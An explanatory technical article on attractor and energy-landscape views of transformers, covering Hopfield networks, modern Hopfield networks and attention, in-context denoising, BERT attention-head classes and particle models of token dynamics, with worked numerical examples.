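# Attractor and energy-landscape views of transformer internals

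## What energy, attractors and basins mean in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but they come without labels, and there are several competing ideas about how to interpret them. One idea, from physics, is that the numbers behave like a ball on hilly ground, which rolls into the nearest valley and stays there. In this view, the valleys are the model's memories, which include facts, memorized passages and perhaps habits of conversation. Physicists call such a valley an attractor and the height of the ground the energy.

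Much of this vocabulary comes from a model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. It has since been useful in neuroscience. Khona and Fiete (2021) review the evidence in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* and conclude that the brain does build attractor systems and compute with them. This does not automatically apply to transformers, because brain circuits run continuously and feed back on themselves, whereas a transformer produces each piece of text in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers.

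### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

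$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The first addition is attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It then scores the current token and each earlier one by taking the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns the scores $a_1, a_2, \dots$ into positive weights $e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$ that add up to one. If one score is higher than another by one, its weight is about 2.7 times as large. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Each layer runs many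 such heads in parallel.

The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which processes each token separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Much of the research on where models store facts focuses on these layers.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model divides the logits by a number called the temperature and applies softmax to get probabilities. The sampling program then draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token.

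### States, repeated steps and resting places

Khona and Fiete define a dynamical system as a set of variables and all the rules that determine how they change. The state is the values of those variables at one moment. If time moves in steps, then $u_{t+1} = F(u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $F$ is the update applied at every step.

A fixed point is a state that the repeated step leaves unchanged, $F(u^*) = u^*$. An attractor is a state, or a minimal set of states, that all nearby states approach. Not every fixed point is an attractor. A pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point, but the smallest push makes it fall. The standard test for whether a fixed point is an attractor uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input of $F$ changes its output. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at the fixed point has magnitude less than one, small disturbances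 die out and the fixed point is an attractor. An attractor can also be a cycle that the system repeats forever, or a chaotic set in which it moves without ever repeating itself.

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end up at that attractor. A metastable state looks like an attractor for a long time, but the system eventually leaves it. Noise in any real system can push a state out of a basin, so in practice the difference between an attractor and a metastable state often depends on how long one observes the system.

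In measured systems, Khona and Fiete look for three signs of an attractor: states gather in a small part of the available space, return there after a disturbance, and stay there for a long time without anything outside holding them in place. If a chatbot keeps answering in French because an instruction to do so is still in its context, the last condition isn't met, so its persistence in French is not evidence of an attractor.

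An energy function assigns every state a number that never rises as the system runs. If a system has an energy function with a lowest value, it cannot cycle through states, and its resting states are the function's minima.

### Hopfield's network of 1982

All of these terms have an exact meaning in Hopfield's network, which is an associative memory: a system that returns a stored item when given a partial, noisy or related cue. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, reconstructs it in detail. The network has $N$ units, each of which is either $+1$ or $-1$. A number $J_{ij}$ gives the influence of unit $j$ on unit $i$, the influence is the same in both directions, and no unit influences itself. The repeated step picks one unit, adds up the influence of all the others, $h_i = \sum_j J_{ij} s_j$, and sets the unit to the sign of that sum. To store a pattern $\xi$, one sets $J_{ij}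 = \xi_i \xi_j$, so that units which agree in the pattern support each other and units which differ oppose each other. For several patterns, one adds up the contributions. The energy is

$$E(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Suppose a network of six units stores one pattern, $(+1,+1,+1,-1,-1,-1)$, and starts from a damaged copy in which the first and fourth units are wrong, $(-1,+1,+1,+1,-1,-1)$. The energy of this state is 1. The other five units push the first unit with a total of $+3$, so it flips to $+1$ and the energy falls to $-5$. The fourth unit now receives a push of $-5$, so it flips to $-1$ and the energy falls to $-15$. The network has now completed the pattern, and it stops changing because every unit has the same sign as the push it receives.

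This toy example has only 64 possible states, so it can be mapped completely. The 22 states with at most two errors always settle into the stored pattern and form its basin. Another 22 settle into the mirror image, $(-1,-1,-1,+1,+1,+1)$, an equally deep minimum that was not stored. The remaining 20 have exactly three errors and lie on the ridge between the two basins, at energy 3, where the outcome depends on which unit updates first.

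If unit $i$ flips, the energy changes by $2 s_i h_i$, where $s_i$ is the unit's old value. A unit flips only when $s_i$ and $h_i$ have opposite signs, so this change is negative and the energy never rises. This proof assumes that the influences are symmetric, since otherwise there is generally no single energy function for all the units. It also assumes that the units update one at a time. If two units influence each other with strength $-1$, start with the same value and update simultaneously, they alternate forever between both being $+1$ and both being $-1$.

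The proof also does not show that the network finds the right memory. Patterns stored in the same connections interfere with each other, which creates false minima, such as blends of three stored patterns. In Dehghani's example, a network of 400 units storing 18 random patterns recovers one of them perfectly after 28% of its units are flipped. Retrieval breaks down beyond a limit that later theory put at about $0.138N$ random patterns for $N$ units, or about 55 for a network of this size.

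### Four different things that repeat

The repeated step is clear in Hopfield's network, but a language model has at least four candidates for it, and people have used the word "attractor" for all of them.

| Repeated step | State | What changes between steps | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update rule, applied again and again | One vector | Only the state | When the state settles |
| Successive layers | The residual stream of all tokens | The state and the weights | After a fixed number of layers |
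| Generated tokens | The whole text so far | The state, which also grows | At an end marker or length limit |
| Conversation turns | The transcript so far | The state, plus whatever the other speaker adds | When someone ends the conversation |

Hopfield's original network uses a single update rule, and so does the modern Hopfield network, a later version with continuous states whose update has the form of attention. The classical definitions of energy, attractor and basin apply unchanged to both.

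The attractor picture fits awkwardly when the steps are layers, because each layer has its own weights and the energy landscape would therefore change at every step. A fixed point would have to be a state that every remaining layer leaves unchanged. The process is also short. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, counts between 6 and about 100 layers in practice, and points out that concepts like "attractor", which describe long-run behavior, have to be replaced by finite-time versions.

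Theorems about how tokens evolve across layers rely on simplifying assumptions. *On Transformer Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier proofs that tokens gather into clusters when the weights are the same at every layer and the depth is unlimited. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, treats the layer number as time and finds that the main attractor is a consensus, in which all tokens point in one direction set by the value matrix. Altafini reports that the learned weight matrices of a real transformer support this finding. The evidence from activations is less clear. Farid measured how closely the tokens in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. With random weights, agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, much as the theory predicts. In the trained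 model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 throughout, so any drift toward consensus was hard to see.

Another option is to change the definition. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) define a basin as the set of internal states that lead to the same output. To probe these basins, they suppressed the contribution of attention from a chosen layer onward in a GPT-style model. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression started at a later layer, though the pattern varied by token. They acknowledge that these are not attractor basins in the strict sense. The definition is workable but weak, because any procedure that gives many inputs the same answer has basins of this kind. Even sorting whole numbers into odd and even would qualify, although it involves no movement toward an attractor.

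Generated tokens make a better candidate, because the weights stay the same and each output becomes part of the next input. But the text keeps growing, so the state never returns to an earlier one. Farid therefore treats claims about loops as claims about the most recent tokens only. The clearest example is the repetition loop, in which a model keeps producing the same phrase. In twelve such loops from GPT-2, the chance of leaving during one cycle depended on temperature in nearly the way that physics predicts for a particle escaping from a well. The depth of the well corresponded to the gap between the logit of the repeated token and that of its best competitor. The well deepened as the phrase repeated and then levelled off. The loop is therefore metastable, meaning that at any temperature above zero the model should eventually leave it, even if that takes a very long time.

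These terms apply even more loosely when each step is a conversation turn. One turn contains hundreds of token steps, and researchers have to reduce the transcript to something they can track, such as its topic or tone, so the result may depend on that choice. If the other speaker is a person, the system also receives outside input at every turn, and a conversation's stability may reflect the person more than the model. Two models talking to each other are closer to a closed system.

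### Two landscapes that are easy to confuse

An energy landscape in Hopfield's sense is different from the loss landscape, which most people who have read about machine learning have seen pictured as a ball rolling downhill. The loss landscape describes training, when an algorithm changes the model's weights little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. The state is the full set of weights, which can run to billions of numbers, and the height of the ground is the loss. Hopfield's energy landscape is defined over activations and describes what happens while the model runs, when the weights are fixed.

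The loss landscape and the energy landscape over activations are connected, since training produces the weights and the weights determine what the activations do. But a minimum of one need not correspond to a minimum of the other. *A note on the physical interpretation of neural PDE's* (2025) argues that when a network has a steady state across layers, there is no reason for that state to coincide with a minimum of the loss, so there is no reason to wait for the network to reach it before reading off an answer.

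A third use of "energy" is close to a figure of speech. Any softmax can be written as a formula from statistical physics in which the energy of a token is its negative logit. This is correct and sometimes useful, as in the calculation about repetition loops, but it does not imply that anything inside the model moves toward lower energy.

### Memory without an energy function

The proof for Hopfield's network requires symmetric connections, which transformers lack. Dehghani points out that a standard transformer applies a finite stack of different layers and does not usually descend a single symmetric energy function to equilibrium. Pham (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, argues that the approach can still apply to such systems, because a memory recovers an item from a damaged cue by means of the basin around that item. In Pham's view, energy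 functions matter because they are one way to produce basins. If basins can arise in some other way, a system can be an associative memory without having an energy function.

The other way, according to Pham, is a common method of training. *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* (D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues, 2025) provides the underlying result. It uses a network of $\pm 1$ units like Hopfield's but applies conditional-likelihood training, in which each unit learns to predict its own value in the stored patterns from the values of all the others. Each unit is in effect a small classifier with its own weights, so $J_{ij}$ need not equal $J_{ji}$, and in general no energy function exists.

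If every unit predicts its value correctly, the stored pattern is a fixed point, but it may be an unstable one. Whether it has a basin depends on each unit's margin, defined for unit $i$ as $M_i = \xi_i \sum_j J_{ij} \xi_j$. Flipping one of the other units changes this margin by at most $2|J_{ij}|$, so a unit with a large margin still gives the right value after several others have been corrupted. If all units have large margins, the network restores the pattern after such corruption, which means the pattern has a basin.

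Training enlarges the margins by itself. Each stored pattern pushes the connection $J_{ij}$ by an amount proportional to

$$\xi_i \xi_j \,\bigl(1 - \tanh M_i\bigr)$$

The first factor is Hopfield's storage rule. The second is close to one while the margin is small and shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. So early in training, the network stores patterns much as Hopfield's does. Later, nearly all of the change goes to the patterns with the smallest margins, until the smallest margin is about as large as it can be for weights of a given overall size. D'Amico and colleagues found basins around random patterns at a load of 0.4 patterns per unit, nearly three times what the classical rule can hold. Pham repeated the exercise and, at every load tested, measured larger basins than the margins alone guarantee.

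The argument does establish that an associative memory can work without an energy function. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that clusters and metastable states in simplified attention models do not require one.

It is much less clear how far the argument applies to ordinary language models. As Pham observes, they too train on conditional likelihood, but a chatbot's model learns to predict each token only from the earlier ones, and it never revises a token during generation. The repair process in the small network requires that every unit can be corrected using all the others. Text diffusion models, which Pham used for the main language experiments, allow this, but most deployed language models do not. The margin calculation also assumes that each prediction is a simple weighted sum, whereas a transformer computes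 it with a deep network.

Giving up the energy function also means losing a single proof that the system settles from every starting state. Some states may settle while others cycle or behave chaotically, and such behavior appears even in quite simple models in the same paper on self-attention. The only way to find out what a system does is to run it.

### What to ask of a claim and of a tool

It follows that a missing energy function does not refute a claim about attractors, and that a picture of valleys does not support one. Dehghani proposes measuring whether disturbed states relax toward the same place again and how far the basin extends. Together with the definitions above, that gives four requirements for an attractor claim:

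- It names the state.
- It names the repeated step.
- Varied starting states converge to the same place.
- The state returns there after a disturbance.

A true claim can still be useless in practice. Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism which researchers have confirmed by experiment does not automatically give them reliable control over the behavior. Simpler tools also exist already. One is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, directly from the activations. A tool built on the attractor view should therefore predict a behavior, or change it, better than each of these:

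- a probe trained on the same activations;
- a plain measure of distance between activations;
- reading what the model wrote.

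## Attention as one step of memory retrieval

The most exact link between transformers and attractors concerns a single attention head. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) showed that the attention formula is also the update rule of an associative memory called the modern Hopfield network, with the query as the damaged cue and the keys as the stored patterns. This network has an energy function whose minima are attractors in the strict sense. The algebra is not disputed, but it is less clear how much it explains about a trained transformer, which applies the rule only once in each layer.

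### Sharper energies hold more patterns

The modern Hopfield network came out of attempts to raise the capacity of Hopfield's original one. Write the stored patterns as vectors $x_1, \dots, x_M$, each with $N$ entries of $\pm 1$, and the state as $s$. The dot product $x_k \cdot s$, called the overlap, equals $N$ when the state matches pattern $k$ and is close to zero when the two are unrelated. Apart from a constant, Hopfield's energy depends only on the squares of these overlaps:

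$$E(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{M} (x_k \cdot s)^2$$

Suppose a network of 100 units is in a state that matches one stored pattern. That pattern has an overlap of 100, while an unrelated random pattern typically has an overlap of about 10, positive or negative. Squared, these overlaps contribute 10,000 and 100. But the small contributions add up, and with more than about a dozen patterns they start to push individual units to the wrong value.

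Krotov and Hopfield (*Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, 2016) traced the problem to an energy that falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory. They replaced the square with a steeper function $F$, so that $E(s) = -\sum_k F(x_k \cdot s)$, and called the result a dense associative memory. With $F(z) = z^3$, the contributions in the example become 1,000,000 and 1,000. The repeated step hardly changes. The network picks one unit, compares the energy with that unit at $+1$ and at $-1$, and keeps the value that gives the lower energy.

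The capacity calculation for $F(z) = z^n$ starts with the network in a stored pattern and estimates whether a given unit would flip. The pattern's own contribution means that a flip raises the energy by about $2nN^{n-1}$. The other patterns add a random amount to this change, with variance about $4n^2(2n-3)!!\,M N^{n-1}$, where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. The unit can flip by mistake if the random amount is large enough to cancel the increase. Keeping the probability of this error at a fixed low level allows $M$ to grow in proportion to $N^{n-1}$.

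*On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) uses $F(z) = e^z$ and proves that the number of stored patterns can then grow exponentially with the number of units, and that updating each unit once is enough to repair a damaged pattern. The table gives the capacity at each stage. Its formulas hold for large networks, so the last column is only approximate.

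| $F(z)$ | What counts as success | Random patterns | For $N = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z^2$ | Each unit has at most a 0.5% chance of flipping | $0.14N$ | 14 |
| $z^2$ | A given pattern has no errors | $N / (2 \ln N)$ | 11 |
| $z^3$ | A given pattern has no errors | $N^2 / (6 \ln N)$ | 360 |
| $z^4$ | A given pattern has no errors | $N^3 / (30 \ln N)$ | 7,200 |
| $e^z$ | Every pattern is a fixed point | $e^{\alpha N}$ with $\alpha < 0.347$ | $10^{15}$ |
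| $e^z$ | The network repairs 10% wrong units | $e^{\alpha N}$ with $\alpha < 0.184$ | $10^8$ |
| $e^z$ | The network repairs 25% wrong units | $e^{\alpha N}$ with $\alpha < 0.065$ | 700 |

The last three rows show why two accounts of basin size only appear to conflict. Demircigil and colleagues describe their basins as almost as large as those in the standard Hopfield model, whereas Ramsauer and colleagues say that the basins vanish. Both are right because they describe networks at different loads. At maximum load, the stored patterns are stable, but the network cannot recover them from corrupted versions. A network with larger basins can store far fewer patterns. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) also distinguishes two retrieval criteria, with one threshold for retrieving a randomly chosen pattern and another for retrieving all of them.

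All of these figures assume that the patterns are random and independent. By the $0.14N$ rule, a classical network with 4,096 units should hold about 570 patterns. But in *hopfield layers*, a walkthrough by Ramsauer's group (ml-jku), a network of that size failed to retrieve pictures properly when it stored only six, because the pictures resembled each other. With the exponential energy, retrieval worked even with 24 pictures.

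High capacity in this sense is also different from compression. The theorems show that a huge number of patterns can coexist without disrupting retrieval, but, as Dehghani points out, a memory that stores each pattern explicitly needs more parameters for every pattern it adds.

### From the exponential to softmax

The units in these networks are either $+1$ or $-1$, while a transformer's activations vary continuously. To bridge the gap, Ramsauer and colleagues took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials and added a term that stops the state from growing without limit. Leaving out constants, their energy is

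$$E(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot s}$$

The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The larger it is, the more the best-matching pattern dominates the sum. Differentiating the energy produces softmax:

$$\nabla E(s) = s - \sum_k p_k x_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot s}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot s}}$$

The gradient is zero when the state equals its own weighted average of the patterns. This suggests using the average as the next state:

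$$s_{\text{new}} = \sum_k p_k x_k$$

The update is one step of gradient descent with step size one, since subtracting the gradient from $s$ leaves exactly this sum. The step never raises the energy, although a gradient step can in general overshoot. The proof uses the fact that the log-sum-exp term is convex, so it never falls below its tangent at the current state. Because the energy subtracts this term, replacing it with the tangent gives an upper bound that equals the energy at the current state. The bound is a quadratic, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 - s \cdot \sum_k p_k x_k$ plus a constant, and its minimum is at $\sum_k p_k x_k$, the new state. Moving there cannot raise the bound, so it cannot raise the energy either.

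Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the energy converges to its value at a stationary point, which is a minimum or a saddle. If there are finitely many such points, the state also converges.

"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" counts a pattern as stored if a sphere around it contains a single fixed point that attracts every state in the sphere, and if no two of these spheres overlap. For random patterns of equal length in $d$ dimensions, the network can store at least $\sqrt{p}\, c^{(d-1)/4}$ patterns with probability $1-p$, where $c$ depends on $\beta$, $d$, $p$ and the length of the patterns. This bound grows exponentially with $d$, but it is small in the paper's two worked examples. With $p = 0.001$, it gives about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 11 in 75. These are lower bounds, so the true capacity may be much higher.

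They define the separation of a pattern as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. They also prove that if the separation is large and the query starts close enough, a single update lands within an exponentially small distance of the fixed point.

If a few poorly separated patterns resemble each other and stand apart from the rest, the network has a resting state near their average. If no pattern stands out, it has a resting state near the average of all the patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues call the resting state near a subset's average "metastable", which is confusing because nearby states converge to it and stay there. It is an attractor in the terms used here, and "blend" is a better name.

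### How the terms line up

The update turns into attention once each quantity has a counterpart in an attention head:

| Associative memory | Attention head |
|---|---|
| State $s$ | Query of the current token |
| Stored patterns $x_k$ | Keys of the tokens in the context |
| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key |
| Weights $p_k$ | Attention weights |
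| New state $\sum_k p_k x_k$ | Weighted average of the keys (a real head averages values) |
| Further updates | None |

The first four rows match exactly, but the last two do not match in a normal transformer. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) therefore limits the equality to a single head whose projection matrices are identity matrices, which leave every vector unchanged.

### Three patterns and one query

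To see why the missing updates matter, suppose the stored patterns are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the query is $(0.8, 0.3)$. The query's dot products with the patterns are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.8.

At $\beta = 8$, softmax turns these into weights of 0.982, 0.018 and almost zero, so the new state is about $(0.98, 0.02)$. This first update makes nearly all of the change. Further updates take the state to $(0.9997, 0.0003)$, where it stays. A tiny gap remains because softmax never gives the other patterns a weight of exactly zero.

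At $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and the new state is about $(0.44, 0.34)$, which is not close to any stored pattern. The next updates give $(0.25, 0.39)$, $(0.14, 0.42)$ and $(0.08, 0.43)$, as the state drifts toward a single blend near $(0, 0.44)$. The first update moves the state by 0.36 and leaves it 0.45 away from that blend.

From the mirror-image query $(-0.8, 0.3)$, one step gives $(-0.44, 0.34)$, but repeated steps again converge to $(0, 0.44)$. The two queries give different outputs after one step but share an attractor, so we cannot tell from the attractor which query the head received. We also cannot locate the attractor from the output of one step alone.

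The number of basins depends on $\beta$. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026) shows that the energy has a single basin whenever $\beta \sigma^2 < 2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the patterns. Here $\sigma^2 = 2$, so $\beta = 1$ is just outside the guaranteed range, but the curvature of the energy confirms that there is only one basin. At $\beta = 8$, each of the three patterns has its own basin.

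These values of $\beta$ apply to vectors of length one. A head whose keys have 64 entries uses $\beta = 1/8$. If its queries and keys have length 8, their dot products are 64 times as large as those of unit vectors pointing the same way, so the head behaves like the example at $\beta = 8$. In simulations with 16 random patterns in 64 dimensions, Alswaidan and Varner saw the change from averaging to selecting at a $\beta$ of roughly 5 to 10. A head with vectors of this length would be near that transition, and training could move it toward either averaging or selecting.

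### Where a transformer departs from the memory

A claim about attractors requires a repeated update, and a single attention layer has none. Alswaidan and Varner write that every attention head "implicitly minimizes" the energy, but a single update that lowers the energy does not minimize it unless it gets close to a minimum. Ramsauer and colleagues can reply that one update does get close when patterns are well separated, as at $\beta = 8$. Their theorem on convergence speed supports this, but only for queries that start near a single, well-separated pattern. When they examined trained models, however, they found that most heads averaged over several tokens.

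The stored patterns are the keys of the tokens in the current context, so each prompt creates its own energy landscape, and each token the model writes adds another pattern. The valleys correspond to tokens in the text or to blends of them. They cannot be facts the model learned in training, because the learned weights only determine how tokens become queries and keys. Anyone looking for that knowledge in an energy landscape has to look elsewhere, for example in the feed-forward layers.

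In a Hopfield network, the output is a cleaned-up version of the cue and can serve as the next cue. A real attention head instead returns vectors produced by its value and output matrices, not the keys it matched. For example, suppose the value of each token in the three-pattern example is its key rotated by a quarter turn. At $\beta = 8$, the query $(0.8, 0.3)$ still matches $(1, 0)$ best, but the head returns about $(-0.02, 0.98)$, which is close to a different stored pattern. Using this output as the next query gives an output near $(-1, 0)$, and repeating the step gives one near $(0, -1)$, which isn't a stored pattern. Each of these lookups selects the best-matching key, but the state never settles on the pattern it first matched.

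Farooq (2025), in *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks*, replies to this objection with an energy that includes a separate value matrix and has its minimum at the attention output. The construction holds the attention weights fixed while the state varies. This makes such an energy too easy to find, because for any vector $y$, the function $\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - z \cdot y$ has its minimum at $z = y$. Farooq acknowledges that this version needs no iteration. It expresses the output as an energy minimum, but it does not show that the head retrieves anything by moving through an energy landscape.

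The energy landscape changes from layer to layer, so the next layer does not take a second step of the same retrieval. In self-attention even the stored patterns change, because the next layer computes its keys from token vectors that the current layer has already altered. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats ordinary self-attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network. It uses the general version to design a new attention layer that shares attention scores across layers, and reports that this improves the attention weights. This is evidence that Hopfield theory can suggest useful designs, but it does not show that standard transformers have such a link between layers, since the link had to be added. Researchers have also built architectures in which the repeated steps descend a shared energy.

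### When one step is the right amount

In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) argue that for some tasks one step of retrieval is the correct computation, and that running to convergence would make the answer worse.

In Smart and colleagues' task, each prompt contains a set of clean vectors drawn from some distribution, followed by one more vector from the same distribution with random noise added. The model has to recover the clean version of that last vector. The distribution changes with every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the context rather than memorize it. They use three kinds of distribution: flat subspaces, spheres and clusters.

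The guess that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of all candidate clean vectors, each weighted by its probability given the noisy one. When the clean vectors all have the same length and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, these probabilities are softmax weights with inverse temperature $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$. One attention step over the context then approaches the best possible guess as the context grows. Since $\beta$ falls as the noise increases, the head should average more broadly when the query is noisier.

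The three-pattern example can serve as a test. Suppose that the three patterns are equally likely and that noise of variance 1 turned one of them into the query $(0.8, 0.3)$. The right value is then $\beta = 1$, and the expected squared errors are:

- 0.69 for the result of one step, $(0.44, 0.34)$;
- 0.90 for the blend that repeated steps lead to, $(0, 0.44)$;
- 1.12 for the nearest stored pattern, $(1, 0)$.

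One step works better than repeated steps because it combines the evidence in the query with the evidence in the context. A second step would treat the first estimate as a new noisy observation, and each further step would weaken the influence of the original query. Smart and colleagues show this effect with 20 context points on a circle and very strong noise, where iteration can move the state to a distant minimum that has little to do with the query.

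They also checked whether ordinary training finds this solution by training single attention layers from random starting weights on vectors with 16 entries and contexts of 500 clean examples. The layers came close to the lowest possible error, and the learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, as the theory predicts. The scale did not always match. For clusters, the learned $\beta$ was about 5.1, whereas the formula, which assumes perfectly tight clusters, gives 10. The clusters in the experiment had some width, and the error was still near the minimum.

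With matrices of this form, the trained layer performs exactly one gradient step on a log-sum-exp energy built from the context. This is a good answer to the objection about the single step. It also makes the dependence on context an advantage, since the task requires a memory rebuilt from each prompt. But it weakens the attractor picture, because the best answer comes before the energy reaches its minimum, and the attractor at the minimum is a worse answer.

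It is uncertain how far this extends to language models. The experiments use one layer with one head, and the target is a clean vector instead of the next token. Smart and colleagues point to some similarities with practical transformers. Normalization often gives vectors nearly equal length before they enter attention, and researchers have found trained heads whose matrices resemble multiples of the identity. They call it "an open question" whether several layers together can perform several useful steps of this kind.

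### Sorting the heads of BERT

Ramsauer and colleagues also tried to use the theory as an interpretability tool. They applied it to BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. For each head, they counted how many of the largest attention weights it takes to reach a total of 0.90. A count of 1 means that the head is looking almost entirely at one token. They took the median count over many passages and sorted the heads into four classes. For a text of 512 tokens, the limits are as follows:

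| Class | Median number of tokens | Interpretation in the paper | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | More than 256 | Average over nearly everything | First layers |
| II | 65 to 256 | Large blend | Middle layers |
| III | 17 to 64 | Medium blend | Last layers |
| IV | 16 or fewer | Small blend or single pattern | Middle layers |

They then trained a smaller BERT model to see how the classes develop. Many heads in its middle layers switched to class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, just as the loss dropped sharply, and changed little afterward. They could not say whether the switch caused the drop.

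In 2020, this summary was useful because it described every head with one number and led to a practical proposal. If heads in the lower layers average over most of the text, they may not need to compare queries and keys. Ramsauer and colleagues suggested replacing them with heads that weight tokens by position alone, following a bell curve. For BERT's dimensions, this would cut the parameters used to compute a head's attention weights by a factor of about 95. They also guessed that class III heads gather information for the task and would be the best place to look for improvements.

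The theory contributed less to this result than the labels suggest. The count comes from the attention weights of a single ordinary pass through the model, and computing it requires no knowledge of energy functions. It also doesn't show where iteration would lead. In the three-pattern example at $\beta = 1$, all three weights are needed to reach 0.90 both after the first step and at the final blend, so the count is 3 in both cases even though the states are far apart. Entropy, a standard measure of how evenly weights are spread, would have given a similar ranking. Ramsauer and colleagues mention that earlier studies had made similar observations about the lower layers.

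The classes are also coarse. A head that copies one specific name and a head that averages over sixteen neighboring words both belong to class IV. To tell them apart, one has to look at which tokens a head selects and how the output changes without it, which is how later researchers identified retrieval heads.

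## When transformer layers have an energy function

The energy of a single attention head changes from layer to layer. One way around this is to let all the tokens move at once and look for an energy that depends on all their positions. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet model tokens as particles on a sphere that attention pulls toward each other. For certain weights, the model has an exact energy function, so the classical definition of an attractor applies to a whole stack of layers. Trained transformers probably do not have such weights, so researchers have studied how attention behaves without an energy function and the trade-offs of building one in.

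### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews the model and the theorems about it. The state is the set of directions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of all the tokens in a text, each a vector of length one. The fixed length stands in for normalization, a rescaling step that transformers use to keep token vectors at a controlled size. The repeated step is an attention layer that always has the same weights. The theory also makes each layer's effect very small, so that depth turns into continuous time:

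$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j p_{ij}\, V x_j\Big), \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\,(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_k)}}$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value matrices, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the push parallel to $x_i$, so the token changes direction but not length. The model has one attention head and no feed-forward layers.

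In the simplest version, all three matrices are the identity. Every token then moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens, in which the nearest ones count most. This version has the energy function

$$E = -\frac{1}{2\beta} \sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$$

Rigollet's survey uses the opposite sign, so its energy rises. This energy includes every pair of tokens, and all the tokens move, unlike in the log-sum-exp energy of a single head. With $\beta = 1$, two tokens at right angles have an energy of −3.72, which falls to −5.44 as they merge. Two tokens pointing in exactly opposite directions also stay in place, at energy −3.09, but any small disturbance sends them toward each other.

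The main theorem is that in three or more dimensions, from almost every starting arrangement, all the tokens end up pointing in the same direction. That direction depends on the starting arrangement, so the attractor is the set of all arrangements in which the tokens point the same way, whatever that direction is.

This is an unusual attractor for a theory of memory. A Hopfield network's resting state shows which stored memory the cue resembled, but in the particle model's final state all the tokens are identical, so a language model that reached it would have lost most of the information in its input.

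### Why clusters last

The tokens may take a very long time to converge. For two tokens, the equation above gives the speed at which they approach each other. At $\beta = 1$, the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees in about 1.3 units of time. At $\beta = 10$, this takes about 1,100 units, because each token attends almost entirely to itself.

With many tokens and a large $\beta$, the same effect produces clusters. If the tokens start in several well-separated groups, each group contracts to nearly a single point in a time proportional to $\beta$. The groups then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. This arrangement is near a saddle point, where the energy slopes downward in some direction but only very slightly. Eventually the two closest clusters merge and the energy drops sharply. Another long wait follows, so a plot of the energy against time looks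 like a staircase.

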